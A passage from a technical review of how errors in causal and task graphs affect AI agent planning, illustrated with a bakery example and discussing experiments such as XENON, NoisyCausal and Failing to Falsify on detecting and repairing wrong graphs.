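| Missing precondition | The shared oven needs a key | The agent arrives and can't bake | Yes, at the first attempt |
| Missing side effect | Sesame loaves leave seeds in the tins | The next batch is unsafe for a customer with an allergy | Perhaps only when someone falls ill |
| False precondition | According to the graph, the oven works only on weekdays | The agent turns down orders that need weekend baking | No, because it never tries |
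| Reversed arrow | A queue prompts the staff to put the sign out, but the graph has the sign causing the queue | The agent puts the sign out and no crowd comes | Yes, but only after many days, because sales vary |
| Unlisted shared resource | Two orders need the same twenty tins | Each order passes its checks, but the bakery can't fill both | Only when the orders overlap |
| Right arrows, wrong amounts | A loaf takes 0.55 kg of flour, not 0.5 | 15 kg yields 27 loaves instead of 30 | Yes, if the agent compares the results with its forecast |
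| Delay | Advertisements take two weeks to work | The agent sees no effect after three days and cancels them | Only if the agent waits |
| Missing feedback loop | Customers who find empty shelves stay away afterwards | Baking slightly too little makes demand shrink | Slowly, and the decline may look seasonal |
| Variables that are too coarse | "Flour" covers both wheat and rye | The stock looks sufficient but is the wrong kind | Yes, but the failures look random |
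| A changed world | A broken shelf cuts the oven's output to 8 loaves an hour | Three hours yield 24 loaves | Yes, the next time the agent bakes |

The feedback loop can turn small daily cuts into a large loss of demand. Suppose the agent bakes enough for 90% of the previous day's demand to avoid waste, and every customer who leaves empty-handed stops coming. Demand falls from 40 loaves to 36, then to about 32, and after ten days to about 14. Each day's decision looks sensible to the agent if its graph includes only season and advertising as causes of demand.

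Variables that are too coarse cause trouble because the agent can't represent the real reason for a failure. Fifteen kilograms of flour is sometimes enough for thirty loaves and sometimes not, and no arrow between the existing variables explains the difference. (A graph over a model's own hidden variables can fail in a similar way, as Madapathi found.)

### Why false preconditions persist

When the graph is missing a precondition, the agent tries an action that can't succeed, and the failure is evidence that something is missing. When the graph contains a false precondition, the agent avoids an action that would have worked, so it gets no evidence against the rule. The bakery wastes one trip because of the missing key, but it could lose two days of baking every week for as long as the agent relies on the false rule about weekends.

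*ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, describes two ways a plan can fail when information about preconditions is wrong. A vision-language model checks whether each action's preconditions hold, and a classical planner uses the results. If the model wrongly marks a precondition as unmet, the planner can't use an action it needs and reaches a dead end. If the model wrongly marks a precondition as met, the planner attempts an impossible action and may repeat it endlessly unless the agent learns from the failure.

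Language models also make the permissive mistake when they serve as world models. In an example from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), an agent in ALFWorld considers taking a bottle of soap from a bin. The world model has records of similar actions that worked and predicts that the agent will pick up the bottle, but the environment's actual response is "Nothing happens."

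The asymmetry extends beyond preconditions. An agent can discover that its graph overrates an action by trying it, but it won't try an action that the graph makes look worse than it is. For example, if a manager advertised mainly in quiet weeks, the records could make advertising look less effective than it is, and an agent misled by them would never run the advertisement that could correct its mistake. Over time, experience can remove many of an agent's overly optimistic beliefs while leaving the overly pessimistic ones in place.

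A graph that leaves out an action's side effects can make the action look too good without producing any visible failure. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls problems like this latent failures and distinguishes them from immediate failures, where an unmet precondition stops the plan. If a cook forgets the baking powder, mixing and baking both succeed, but the cake doesn't rise. Some latent failures are also irreversible. Once a board used for raw chicken has contaminated the salad, washing the board doesn't make the salad safe.

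Lu and colleagues asked six language models to write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program then simulated each plan using a hand-checked model of the kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Depending on the language model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 error-free plans.

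The models often seem to have known about the hazards. When GPT-5.4 revised its plans using a checklist that covered food safety, appliances and missing steps, the share with latent failures dropped from 56% to 14%. A written graph could help in a similar way, but only with the side effects its author thought to include. The models in this test planned without a graph, so the results show how easily a planner overlooks side effects but don't measure how often written graphs omit them.

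### Missing and unnecessary links in task graphs

Many agents use a simpler kind of graph, in which the nodes are steps in a task and each arrow means that one step must finish before another starts. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a design called Graph Harness that fixes such a graph before work begins and changes it only by issuing a new version. The paper analyses what would happen if the graph were wrong, but it is a position paper, and Wei has not built or tested the system.

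In Wei's main example, an agent repairing a computer program has to read two files before analysing the fault. If the graph lacks the arrow from one of the files to the analysis, the analysis may start before that file has been read. Graph Harness checks each step's output against stated requirements, so Wei expects the analysis to fail this check and trigger a repair. An unnecessary arrow, such as one that makes the second file search wait for the first, would go undetected, and the agent would finish correctly but take longer than necessary.

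This matches the asymmetry in preconditions, but Wei's account of missing arrows may be too optimistic. A language model that has read only one of the two files can still write a plausible analysis that would pass a format check. In the bakery example, an agent that writes the café's invoice before counting the loaves will produce a correctly formatted invoice for thirty loaves when there are only twenty. The check catches the missing arrow only if it tests for what the missing step would have supplied.

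Unnecessary arrows can waste time, and they can also block a plan that would otherwise work. If the bakery could buy flour from either of two mills, but the graph requires deliveries from both, one closed mill will stop the baking. Wei discusses a similar mistake, in which the graph requires two alternative repairs to succeed when one would be enough. The system would retry the failing repair, try to patch it, and finally have to make a new plan.

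Step size also matters. If a single step covers both file searches, a failure doesn't reveal which search went wrong. Splitting the work into very small steps avoids this but adds overhead to each one.

### Textbook arrows and slow effects

An arrow can be reasonable in general but wrong in a particular place. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town, based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 language-model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. A textbook graph of such an economy would have arrows from tourists to business revenue, and from revenue to wages and prices.

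Only the graph's arrow from tourism to revenue matched the results. Regmi and colleagues found that revenue was 4.6 times as high with twelve times as many arrivals as in the low-tourism condition. Wages were just 3% higher, a difference well within chance, and businesses changed only about 0.3% of their menu prices. Owners could have raised pay or prices but rarely did. An agent that planned to spend its expected pay rise would have run short of money, even though its graph came from a standard account of the economy.

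The same simulation shows how delays can mislead. After two simulated weeks, the agents' wealth rankings had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between first and last. The correlation fell to 0.83 after twelve weeks and 0.75 after twenty-six, although only one run lasted twenty-six weeks. Someone who stopped after two weeks might have concluded that nothing in the town affects who is rich. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests an advertisement for only three days, sees no effect, and deletes the advertisement's arrow from its causal graph.

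### How errors grow along the arrows

An error in one variable affects every variable downstream of it. If three arrows in a row each multiply a change by 1.5, an error at the start becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times as large at the end. The squared error becomes about 11.4 times as large. With factors of 0.5, the error would shrink to an eighth of its original size.

This is as true of a correct graph with slightly inaccurate mechanisms as of a faulty one. A causal model avoids the bias that confounding causes, but it has to estimate a mechanism for each variable, and the errors in these estimates add up. Song and Cai work out when the causal model is still better. Their Theorem 4 compares the squared errors of the two models for a service j, when the agent acts on a service k:

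R_int(F_obs; j) − R_int(F̂_causal; j) ≥ γ²‖T·V·μ‖² − ε × (Σ ‖T_v‖)²

The first term on the right is the confounding error from their Theorem 2. In the second term, ε is the largest mean squared error of any single mechanism, and T_v is the total effect of service v on j. The sum covers j itself, where T_v is 1, and every service that affects j. If the right-hand side is positive, the causal model predicts better than a model fitted to observations.

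Suppose confounding makes the observational forecast for the first variable in the chain 24 loaves too high, as in the old manager's records. The chain multiplies this error by 3.375, so the squared error at the end is (3.375 × 24)², or about 6,560. The causal model has four mechanisms, whose errors are multiplied by 3.375, 2.25, 1.5 and 1 by the end of the chain. The square of the sum of these factors is about 66. The theorem guarantees an advantage only if 66ε is less than 6,560, so each mechanism's typical error must be below about 10 loaves. If each mechanism is off by 15 loaves, the causal model could do worse than the observational forecast.

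The guarantee is cautious because it assumes all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the limit would be about 18 loaves per mechanism.

The guarantee also requires the learned graph to contain every true arrow, so it holds with at least the probability given by the paper's Theorem 3. Neither the guarantee nor the theorem accounts for false arrows, which can carry errors to services that should not be affected. If the learned graph contains any, the condition on ε may not be enough.

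Theorem 6 concerns repeated propagation. Let B be a matrix that lists the strength of every direct arrow. Then B² contains the effects along paths of two arrows, B³ those along paths of three, and so on. The total effect of the mechanisms' errors depends on the sum

I + B + B² + B³ + …

where I stands for each error's effect on its own variable. Whether the sum settles down depends on the eigenvalues of B, which are the factors by which B multiplies certain combinations of errors at each pass. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, the sum is finite. If one of them equals 1 or is larger than 1 in size, and the errors include the matching combination, the total error grows without limit.

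Errors can grow without limit only if the graph has a feedback loop. In a graph without loops, every path ends, so the powers of B are all zero beyond the length of the longest path. The sum then has finitely many terms, however strong the arrows are, though the errors can still become very large.

The bakery has no loop within a day but has one across days, because cash buys flour, flour becomes bread, and bread brings in cash. Suppose the agent leaves out a daily electricity cost of €4, and each extra euro in the morning becomes r extra euros by the next morning.

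| Value of r | How far the cash forecast is too high |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never more than €8 |
| 1 | €4 more each day, or €120 after 30 days |
| 1.2 | About €4,700 after 30 days |

Theorem 6, like Theorem 2, assumes linear effects. In reality, the oven's capacity and the number of customers would stop the growth long before the error in cash reached €4,700.

Theorem 6 also gives an upper limit for the total squared error, which is ε divided by the smallest value of |1 − λ|², where λ runs over the eigenvalues of B. The formula requires B to be a normal matrix, so it doesn't apply to loop-free graphs, whose matrices are normal only if the graph has no arrows. All the eigenvalues of a loop-free graph are zero, so the formula would imply that errors never grow, yet the chain of three arrows made the squared error 11.4 times as large.

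Song and Cai offer their test with deeper layers of services as support for the theorem. The observational model's disadvantage tended to grow with depth, but the test covered only six depths and the rank correlation was 0.54. With so few depths, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

### Why counting wrong arrows misjudges the harm

Researchers often score a learned graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that differ from the true graph, as Yu and Lu did for ADAM. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, show that two graphs with the same structural Hamming distance can differ greatly in how well they predict the effects of actions.

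Take three variables: season, advertising and demand. Suppose advertising has no effect on this street, so the true graph has only two arrows, from season to advertising and from season to demand. As before, festival weeks bring demand of 100 loaves and other weeks 40, and the manager advertised in 90% of festival weeks and 10% of the others. Now compare two learned graphs, each with one mistake:

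- The first has an extra arrow from advertising to demand.
- The second reverses the arrow between season and advertising, so that advertising appears to cause the season.

Each graph has a structural Hamming distance of 1. To estimate the effect of advertising, the agent compares weeks that match on advertising's direct causes in the graph. With the extra arrow, the direct cause is still the season. The agent finds demand of 100 in festival weeks and 40 in other weeks, with or without an advertisement, and correctly concludes that advertising has no effect on demand. With the reversed arrow, advertising has no causes in the graph, so the agent compares all weeks. It finds average demand of 94 with an advertisement and 46 without, and concludes that advertising raises demand by 48 loaves.

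The structural intervention distance counts mistakes of this kind. It is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong prediction of how setting the first variable affects the second.

| Effect | Graph with the extra arrow | Graph with the reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Season on advertising | right | wrong |
| Season on demand | right | right |
| Advertising on season | right | wrong |
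| Advertising on demand | right | wrong |
| Demand on season | right | right |
| Demand on advertising | right | right |
| Structural intervention distance | 0 | 3 |

In Peters and Bühlmann's example with five variables, adding one extra arrow gives a distance of 0, while reversing one arrow gives a distance of 8. They prove that a single wrong arrow in a graph of p variables can make up to 2(p − 1) predictions wrong. In the bakery's graph of seven variables, that would be up to 12 of the 42 predictions.

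Peters and Bühlmann's distance between the true graph and the learned one is zero whenever the learned graph contains every true arrow, no matter how many false ones it adds. This is because they assume unlimited data, from which one could tell that the extra arrows have no effect. With limited data, extra arrows cause harm, and Madapathi's planner was less safe when its model kept almost every arrow.

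Because of the same assumption, the measure does not penalize some missing arrows. If advertising sells 10 loaves but the graph lacks the arrow from advertising to demand, the measure still counts the prediction of advertising's effect as right, because someone could find the 10 loaves in the records by comparing weeks in the same season. A planner that follows the arrows would not make that comparison, because it would assume that advertising does nothing.

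Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets*, criticise both measures because the Hamming distance ignores what the graphs mean, while the intervention distance can be zero for different graphs and can change when the true and learned graphs are swapped. They propose a distance based on which graphs are special cases of others. But for ordinary causal graphs, whose links all have a direction and form no loops, it coincides with a version of the Hamming distance, so it doesn't measure harm to plans either.

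None of the three measures accounts for the agent's goal. For the café's order, a mistake about season and advertising is harmless, but the missing electricity arrow ruins the plan. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) similarly reports that, for world models in general, the prediction errors that predict planning quality are those relevant to the decision. A practical test of a graph would therefore compare the plans it produces with those the true graph would produce.

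### Why planners find their models' mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will look about 1.5 units better than it is. With 100 plans, the figure rises to about 2.5. This overestimate comes entirely from choosing the highest score, since the model isn't biased towards any plan.

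Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their paper on the subject that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Random errors seldom change the choice when one plan is clearly the best.

If the plans are equally good, the agent gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. It can lose a great deal when the model estimates some plans more accurately than others. Suppose there is an eleventh plan worth exactly 1 unit, and the agent's estimate of it is exact, while the other ten are worth 0 and their estimates still have random errors. At least one of the ten will look better than the eleventh about 82% of the time, so the agent will usually choose a worthless plan over a good one.

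A mistake in a graph is worse than random error because it biases the agent towards every plan that relies on the mistake. Suppose the bakery could also buy finished loaves for €0.70 each. The graph omits electricity, so it puts the cost of baking at €0.50 a loaf when the true cost is €0.90, and the agent bakes everything itself. A more thorough search would only find more ways to use the oven, because that is where the graph understates the cost.

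Experiments with learned world models show the same pattern. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes an earlier case from Boney and colleagues in which a planner kept revising its plan to score better under the model. The predicted reward stayed high while the true reward fell. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent in a multiplayer game proposed candidate moves, and a language model predicted the board after each. This helped mainly when the model had information about what the other players would do. In the task where the agent gained almost nothing, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the real one.

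In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm learned by practising inside a fixed world model. In some of its failures, the world model predicted that a cube would "magically" attach to the arm, but the arm missed it. Better search could not solve this problem, because the model already predicted that the plan would succeed.

### Experiments with damaged graphs

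Few experiments deliberately damage a graph to find out what happens. Two from 2026 do, but neither tests an agent that plans with a damaged causal graph.

In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026), a language model reads some records and makes a plan of about 15 decisions, such as which supplier to use and who must approve the purchase. It then extracts a graph that links each decision to the facts and other decisions it depends on. The facts change four times. After each change, a program follows the graph's arrows to find the decisions that may be out of date, and the language model recalculates only those. A plan counts as correct only if every decision in it is right.

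Retinraj damaged the graphs for 30 tasks with each of two OpenAI models:

| Graph | Correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Decisions reviewed per change | Correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol | Decisions reviewed per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 88.3% | 5.9 | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| About 30% of links removed | 0% | 3.6 | 0% | 3.2 |
| False links added | 90.0% | 9.5 | 71.7% | 9.1 |
| Indirect links ignored | 9.2% | 2.2 | 9.2% | 2.1 |

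Missing links greatly reduced accuracy because the program never reviewed the decisions it could no longer reach, and one outdated decision is enough to make a plan wrong. If a plan depends on ten links and each has a 70% chance of remaining in the graph, all ten remain only about 3% of the time. False links left accuracy about the same but added more than 60% to the number of decisions under review. These false links were mild, however, because they all led to a field with no bearing on the decisions, so they triggered needless reviews without pointing to a wrong answer.

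Even the undamaged graphs had gaps. In the full study of 120 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's graphs contained 82% of the true links, and 73% of its plans were correct. When it recalculated everything from all the facts, or used a graph with every true link, all of its plans were correct. A typical gap arose when the first supplier was suitable, so the model never read about the others. The graph had enough information for a correct first plan, but not enough to revise it when that supplier became unsuitable, because it had no link to the alternatives.

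*NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026) measured how errors in a causal graph affect a language model's answers to questions about short stories. Each story came from a graph of three to seven variables. With the correct graph, the model answered 85.0% of 1,000 questions correctly. Deleting one arrow lowered this to 81.7%, adding a false arrow to 76.8%, and reversing an arrow to 73.2%. In a separate comparison, the model did worse with a randomly rewired graph (60.9%) than with no graph (65.3%).

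The details of Xu and Fu's work call for some caution, because the answer marked correct in one worked example doesn't match the question. The story gives an infection rate of 10% and the question asks for the infection rate, but the marked answer is 2.5%, which is the share of people still infected after three days.

The two experiments gave different results on whether missing or false arrows are worse, probably because they used the graphs differently. Retinraj's program used the graph to choose what the language model saw, so a missing arrow hid information completely. Xu and Fu gave their model the whole story as well as the graph, so it could fill in a missing arrow from the text, but a false or reversed arrow contradicted the text and could lead it to the wrong answer. Retinraj also removed nearly a third of the arrows, whereas Xu and Fu changed only one.

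## Can an agent notice that its graph is wrong and repair it?

An agent can find some of its graph's mistakes by comparing predictions with results. The graph behind the café's order had no arrow from oven-hours to cash. After the first day's purchase and baking, the agent expects to have €10 but finds only €2. One hour of baking remains, so it still has time to repair the graph:

1. Before acting, the agent predicts 5 kg of flour, 20 loaves and €10.
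2. It buys the flour and bakes for two hours.
3. It compares each prediction with the result. Flour and loaves match, but cash is €8 short.
4. It looks for the faulty part. All the causes of cash in the graph had their expected values, so either the mechanism for cash is wrong or a cause is missing.
5. It revises the graph. The oven ran for two hours, so the agent adds an arrow from oven-hours to cash, at €4 an hour.
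6. It tests the new graph, which predicts that the next hour will cost €4. If the hour costs €8, the oven may have a flat daily charge instead.

The graph helps most with the fourth step. If a broken shelf cuts the day's output to 16 loaves, sales fall too, and both loaves and cash differ from the forecast. Flour and oven-hours were as expected, so the agent can trace the problem to the mechanism for loaves and leave the one for cash alone. This works only if the agent measures the variables in between.

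The agent also has to allow for chance when it compares its forecasts with results. Suppose it investigates any result outside the range that should contain 95% of outcomes. If it makes seven independent forecasts a day, it would investigate at least one result on about 30% of days even if its graph were correct.

### One failure, several explanations

If the agent arranges to bake 20 loaves and gets none, the graph may lack a precondition, the agent may be wrong about the present state, or someone may have carried out a step badly. The table shows how invented starting probabilities for these explanations change as the agent learns more. A slip in execution is assumed to have a one-in-ten chance of happening again, while the other two problems are assumed to persist until someone fixes them.

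| Explanation | Bakery case | After one failure | After a second failure | After finding flour in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The oven needs a key | 20% | 36% | 80% |
| Wrong belief about the state | The storeroom is empty, but the records show 10 kg | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| Badly executed step | The booking had the wrong date | 50% | 9% | 20% |

If the action fails again, a slip becomes a much less likely explanation, but the agent still can't tell whether its graph is missing a precondition or one of its beliefs is wrong. It has to look in the storeroom to find out. The agent should add an arrow to the graph if a precondition is missing, correct its record if a belief is wrong, and try again if it slipped. An agent that changed its graph after every slip would fill it with false preconditions.

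### XENON: ruling out actions before changing the graph

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, present XENON, an agent that keeps its graph of required items separate from its memory of which actions work. A language model drafts the graph, but an algorithm revises it:

1. The language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lists what each of 67 goal items requires. If it mentions an item that isn't yet in the graph, XENON asks for that item's requirements too. Three plans written by people supply some correct entries.
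2. To obtain an item, XENON follows the arrows back to find what it lacks. For each missing item, it needs one of three actions: mining, crafting or smelting. It reuses an action that has worked for that item, or asks the language model to choose.
3. A separate program, the controller, carries out the action and reports success or failure.
4. XENON counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item. It rules out an action when F ≥ S + 2.
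5. If it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the requirements are wrong. It discards them and clears its record of actions for that item.
6. It writes new requirements by analogy, copying those of the items with the most similar names among the ones it has already obtained. The quantities increase with each revision.
7. If the count of revisions passes three, XENON suspects that the item doesn't exist and removes it from other items' requirements. In case the item is real but difficult, XENON sets its requirements to eight of every resource it has used so far.
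8. When XENON first obtains an item by crafting or smelting, it replaces its guess with what the action actually used.

An iron nugget requires an iron ingot. When Lee and colleagues asked the language model to correct itself, it repeated its earlier answer of iron ore and a crafting table. XENON can instead copy the requirements of iron ingots, pickaxes and shovels, which include the necessary ingot along with unnecessary ore, coal and sticks. After the agent crafts a nugget, only an ingot is gone from its inventory, so XENON removes the other items from the nugget's requirements.

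XENON can therefore make much of the repair after a single success. It learns the recipe from changes in its inventory, although Lee and colleagues describe the feedback as only success or failure. The method is weaker for mining, which doesn't use up the tool as an ingredient, so XENON records the best pickaxe it is carrying as the requirement. If it first mines coal with a stone pickaxe, it will wrongly record that coal requires one, when a wooden pickaxe is enough.

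The action memory can also mislead XENON. If XENON has never obtained an item, it revises the item's requirements only after six failures, two for each action. If mining is the right action but the controller fails half the time, there is a 25% chance that the first two attempts both fail. XENON may then discard correct requirements. Wrong beliefs about what the agent has matter little in these tests, because XENON receives an exact list of its inventory.

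### How much the repairs helped

The language model's first draft was poor. It named the right requirements for 23% of the 75 items, and for only 8% did it also get the quantities right. More than half of its lists left out something necessary, and more than half included something unnecessary. 8% of the items did not exist, which made other items impossible to obtain by following the graph.

Lee and colleagues then measured the share of the 67 goal items for which each agent had exactly the right requirements after 400 rounds of play. They used two versions of Minecraft. A neural network moves the player in MineRL and often has trouble finding materials, while Mineflayer uses more reliable hand-written code. One rival agent prompted the same language model to correct its own mistakes, and another, adapted from the earlier agent DECKARD, did not revise its failed guesses.

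| Measure | XENON | Language model corrects itself | DECKARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct requirements, MineRL | about 60% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Correct requirements, Mineflayer | about 90% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Correct requirements among 51 items the first graph made unobtainable, MineRL | 51% | 25% | 25% |
| Meals completed in a text-based cooking game | 100% | 75% | 9% |

Self-correction helped in the cooking game, where each step needed just one tool, but not in Minecraft. Lee and colleagues also tested which part of the work the language model could do. They used a text version of Minecraft in which every valid action succeeds, and altered some of the rules. The figures are again the share of items with correct requirements.

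| Requirements revised by | Actions revised by | Usual rules | Altered requirements | Altered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Algorithm | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% |
| Language model | Algorithm | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| Nobody | Algorithm | 53% | 13% | 53% |

The language model could correct actions almost as well as the algorithm under Minecraft's usual rules. Its action corrections helped little when an item that players normally craft had to be mined or smelted instead. Its corrections to the requirements helped somewhat under unusual rules, but far less than the algorithm's.

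These results come from a small model with 7 billion parameters. They show that an algorithm can make up for a weak model's mistakes, but they don't show whether stronger models can revise a graph themselves. In Yu and Lu's tests of ADAM, GPT-4-turbo found the right causes even under altered recipes, though it had records of what each action used and produced.

A better graph led to better plans. In MineRL, XENON obtained the goal item in 54% of attempts on average with the graph it had learned, and in 79% with the true graph. The learned graph did about as well as the true one for gold items (74% and 73%) but much worse for iron items (46% and 83%). For items made with redstone, an ore that conducts power, XENON never succeeded with the learned graph but succeeded 75% of the time with the true one.

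Analogy failed for the redstone items because XENON had never seen redstone used in anything, so it had no example to copy. The language model's first guesses for these items were also entirely wrong. XENON then fell back on gathering eight of every known resource, which the MineRL controller couldn't manage. With the better controller in Mineflayer, XENON learned the requirements of five of the six redstone items.

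Even with the true graph and the same language model, Optimus-1, another Minecraft agent, succeeded only 34% of the time. In 44% of its failed attempts, its plan left out a necessary item even though the prompt listed it. XENON avoids this by planning one item at a time. XENON's scores also depend on a modified game with more accessible ores. In ordinary MineRL, even a planner that always produced correct plans never obtained gold or diamond items, because the controller couldn't find the materials.

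### Testing arrows in a copy of the game

*Causal-aware Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger part in repairing the graph. In the game Crafter, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reads a description of the scene and proposes arrows, such as one from trees to wood. It also suggests goals for a separate agent that learns to play by reinforcement learning.

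To test an arrow, the system sets up a separate copy of the game. For the arrow from trees to wood, it places trees around the player, has the trained agent chop one, and checks whether the amount of wood changes. The agent does not learn during the test, so a change in its skill can't affect the result. The language model then updates the graph.

This is a sensible experiment, but the formal rule in the paper is wrong. It says that there is no causal relationship if

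P(effect | do(cause)) = P(effect | cause)

But the two sides are also equal whenever nothing confounds cause and effect. If advertising affects demand and the bakery decides by coin toss when to advertise, average demand is 80 loaves on both sides, so the rule would delete a true arrow. If advertising has no effect but the old manager tended to advertise in festival weeks, average demand after an advertisement is 94 loaves in the records but 70 when the agent imposes one, so the rule would add a false arrow. The rule should instead compare different settings of the cause, such as demand when the agent advertises and when it doesn't.

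After a million steps, the full system scored 18.9, compared with 14.7 without the tests and 14.9 without the causal graph. PPO, the reinforcement-learning agent with no language model, scored 15.6. An untested graph therefore brought no clear benefit, while the full system led PPO by about three points. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the graph's arrows were right before or after the tests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from repairing the graph.

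The tests also depend on the agent's skill. If the agent can't yet chop a tree, no wood appears, and the system may reject a correct arrow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that poor skills hinder graph updates early in training. During the first 100,000 steps, their system scored 2.35 and PPO scored 2.34. The gap grew to 2.7 points in the last fifth of training.

### Adding arrows without removing any

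TactiCrafter, a system in *PillagerBench* that controls teams of two in Minecraft contests, relies entirely on a language model to revise its causal graph. Its causal module is adapted from ADAM, but the contests last two minutes, which is too short for ADAM's experiments. Instead, GPT-4o reads the players' messages and inventories after each contest and proposes new entries.

The update rule is G ← G′ ∪ G, where G is the old graph and G′ contains the new entries. Updates never delete entries, so a false entry stays in the graph even after a correct one is added. One published graph has an entry in which smelting four potatoes produces nothing, alongside entries in which smelting five or nine produces baked potatoes.

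The graphs were nevertheless quite accurate after 20 contests. In the published examples, all the listed causes and 94.5% of the effects were correct. Typical mistakes were leaving out the seeds from harvested wheat or the empty buckets left after baking a cake. Most of these mistakes were already in the first draft and probably persisted because the agents never took the actions that would have exposed them. The module also tracks only what players carry, so it misses most effects on crops, animals and the ground.

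The graph's accuracy made little difference to the results. TactiCrafter averaged 13.05 points with the causal module and 12.80 without it. Its win rate was slightly higher with the module, but its average point margin against opponents was better without it. The contest descriptions already included most of the rules, so the graph added little information.

### When the agent misjudges the outcome

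The repair loop breaks down if the agent doesn't notice a failure. In *CausalMind*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Lejeune, 2025), a household agent had to fry an egg. It put the egg in the pan without turning on the stove, and often concluded that the egg was cooked. It then had no reason to correct its plan or ask for help, even when a second agent was there to teach it.

Lejeune's thesis assumed, but did not measure, that language models update an agent's internal state by following correlations. To address this, it proposed a learned causal module for the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The module turned sentences about these into numbers, tried to separate the underlying causal variables, and updated them after each observation. It did not contain a graph of resources.

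The module also learned a correlation from its training data, where about 90% of the 200,000 artificial examples had "Move Around" as the next action, and it came to predict that action almost everywhere. Its score for predicting actions fell from 0.95 to 0.36 on examples where a different action was correct. It also rarely recognised completed tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the updates better overall.

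In the simulated kitchen, the agent with this module picked up an egg in 80% of attempts but never fried one. MindForge, a similar agent that updates its state with a language model, picked up an egg in 90% of attempts and fried one in 20%. Neither agent served a fried egg with toast. Evidently, a module described as causal can still learn the wrong thing from misleading training data. Lejeune's results provide little evidence about explicit resource graphs, but they show that an agent needs a reliable way to check outcomes, such as a thermometer in the pan, which would have helped more here than another causal link.

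### Choosing tests that could prove the graph wrong

Even an agent that judges outcomes correctly may choose tests that can't expose its mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers. A program reports whether these fit, and the player guesses again. The game lasts up to 45 rounds.

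Suppose the hidden rule is that the middle number is the largest, but the player guesses that all three must be odd. Proposing 3, 7, 5 gets a "yes", which seems to support the guess. Proposing 2, 7, 5 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because 2 is even. Jhaveri and colleagues call a test compatible if it fits the player's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't.

The study tested eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 incompatible tests for each compatible one. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. The "think in opposites" prompt instructed them to pick a property of their last example and reverse it. The table shows the reasoning models' results in these games and on the blicket detector, the machine that lights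 up for certain objects.

| Model | Number game, plain prompt | Number game, "opposites" | Blickets, plain prompt | Blickets, "opposites" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 57% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | not tested | not tested |

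The prompt helped every reasoning model, but models without step-by-step reasoning gained little in the number game and nothing on average with blickets. Confirmation bias explains only part of the differences in performance. Qwen3-32B found more rules with reasoning than without it, even though a smaller share of its tests were incompatible. QwQ-32B improved with the prompt, although its balance of tests hardly changed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose better tests.

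Jhaveri and colleagues note that compatible tests can refute a guess that is broader than the truth, such as a graph with a missing precondition. But refuting a false precondition requires an incompatible test. To refute the rule that the oven works only on weekdays, the bakery's agent has to try the oven on a Saturday, when the graph predicts it will fail.

### What resists repair

Some effects are too rare for an agent to notice through ordinary experience. If baking blows a fuse once in a hundred times, the agent has to bake about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing this even once. After one blown fuse, it would still have to work out whether baking was the cause.

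Other mistakes leave no chance to try again. In Lejeune's kitchen, the agents often couldn't recover objects they had dropped, so one slip could end the task. The bakery can't safely test whether sesame residue is dangerous by serving it to a customer with an allergy. An agent can test such actions in a simulator, but it will discover the danger only if the simulator's designers included it.

Rule changes are hard to handle because old successes still count as evidence for a graph that is now wrong. Lee and colleagues changed the rules for seven items halfway through a run, and XENON relearned them all, but they told it which items had changed. Without that information, XENON could be very slow to abandon an action, since one that had worked 50 times would have to fail 52 times first. Counting only recent attempts would speed this up, but a few unlucky failures could then make the agent discard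 a correct entry.

### What the remedies cost

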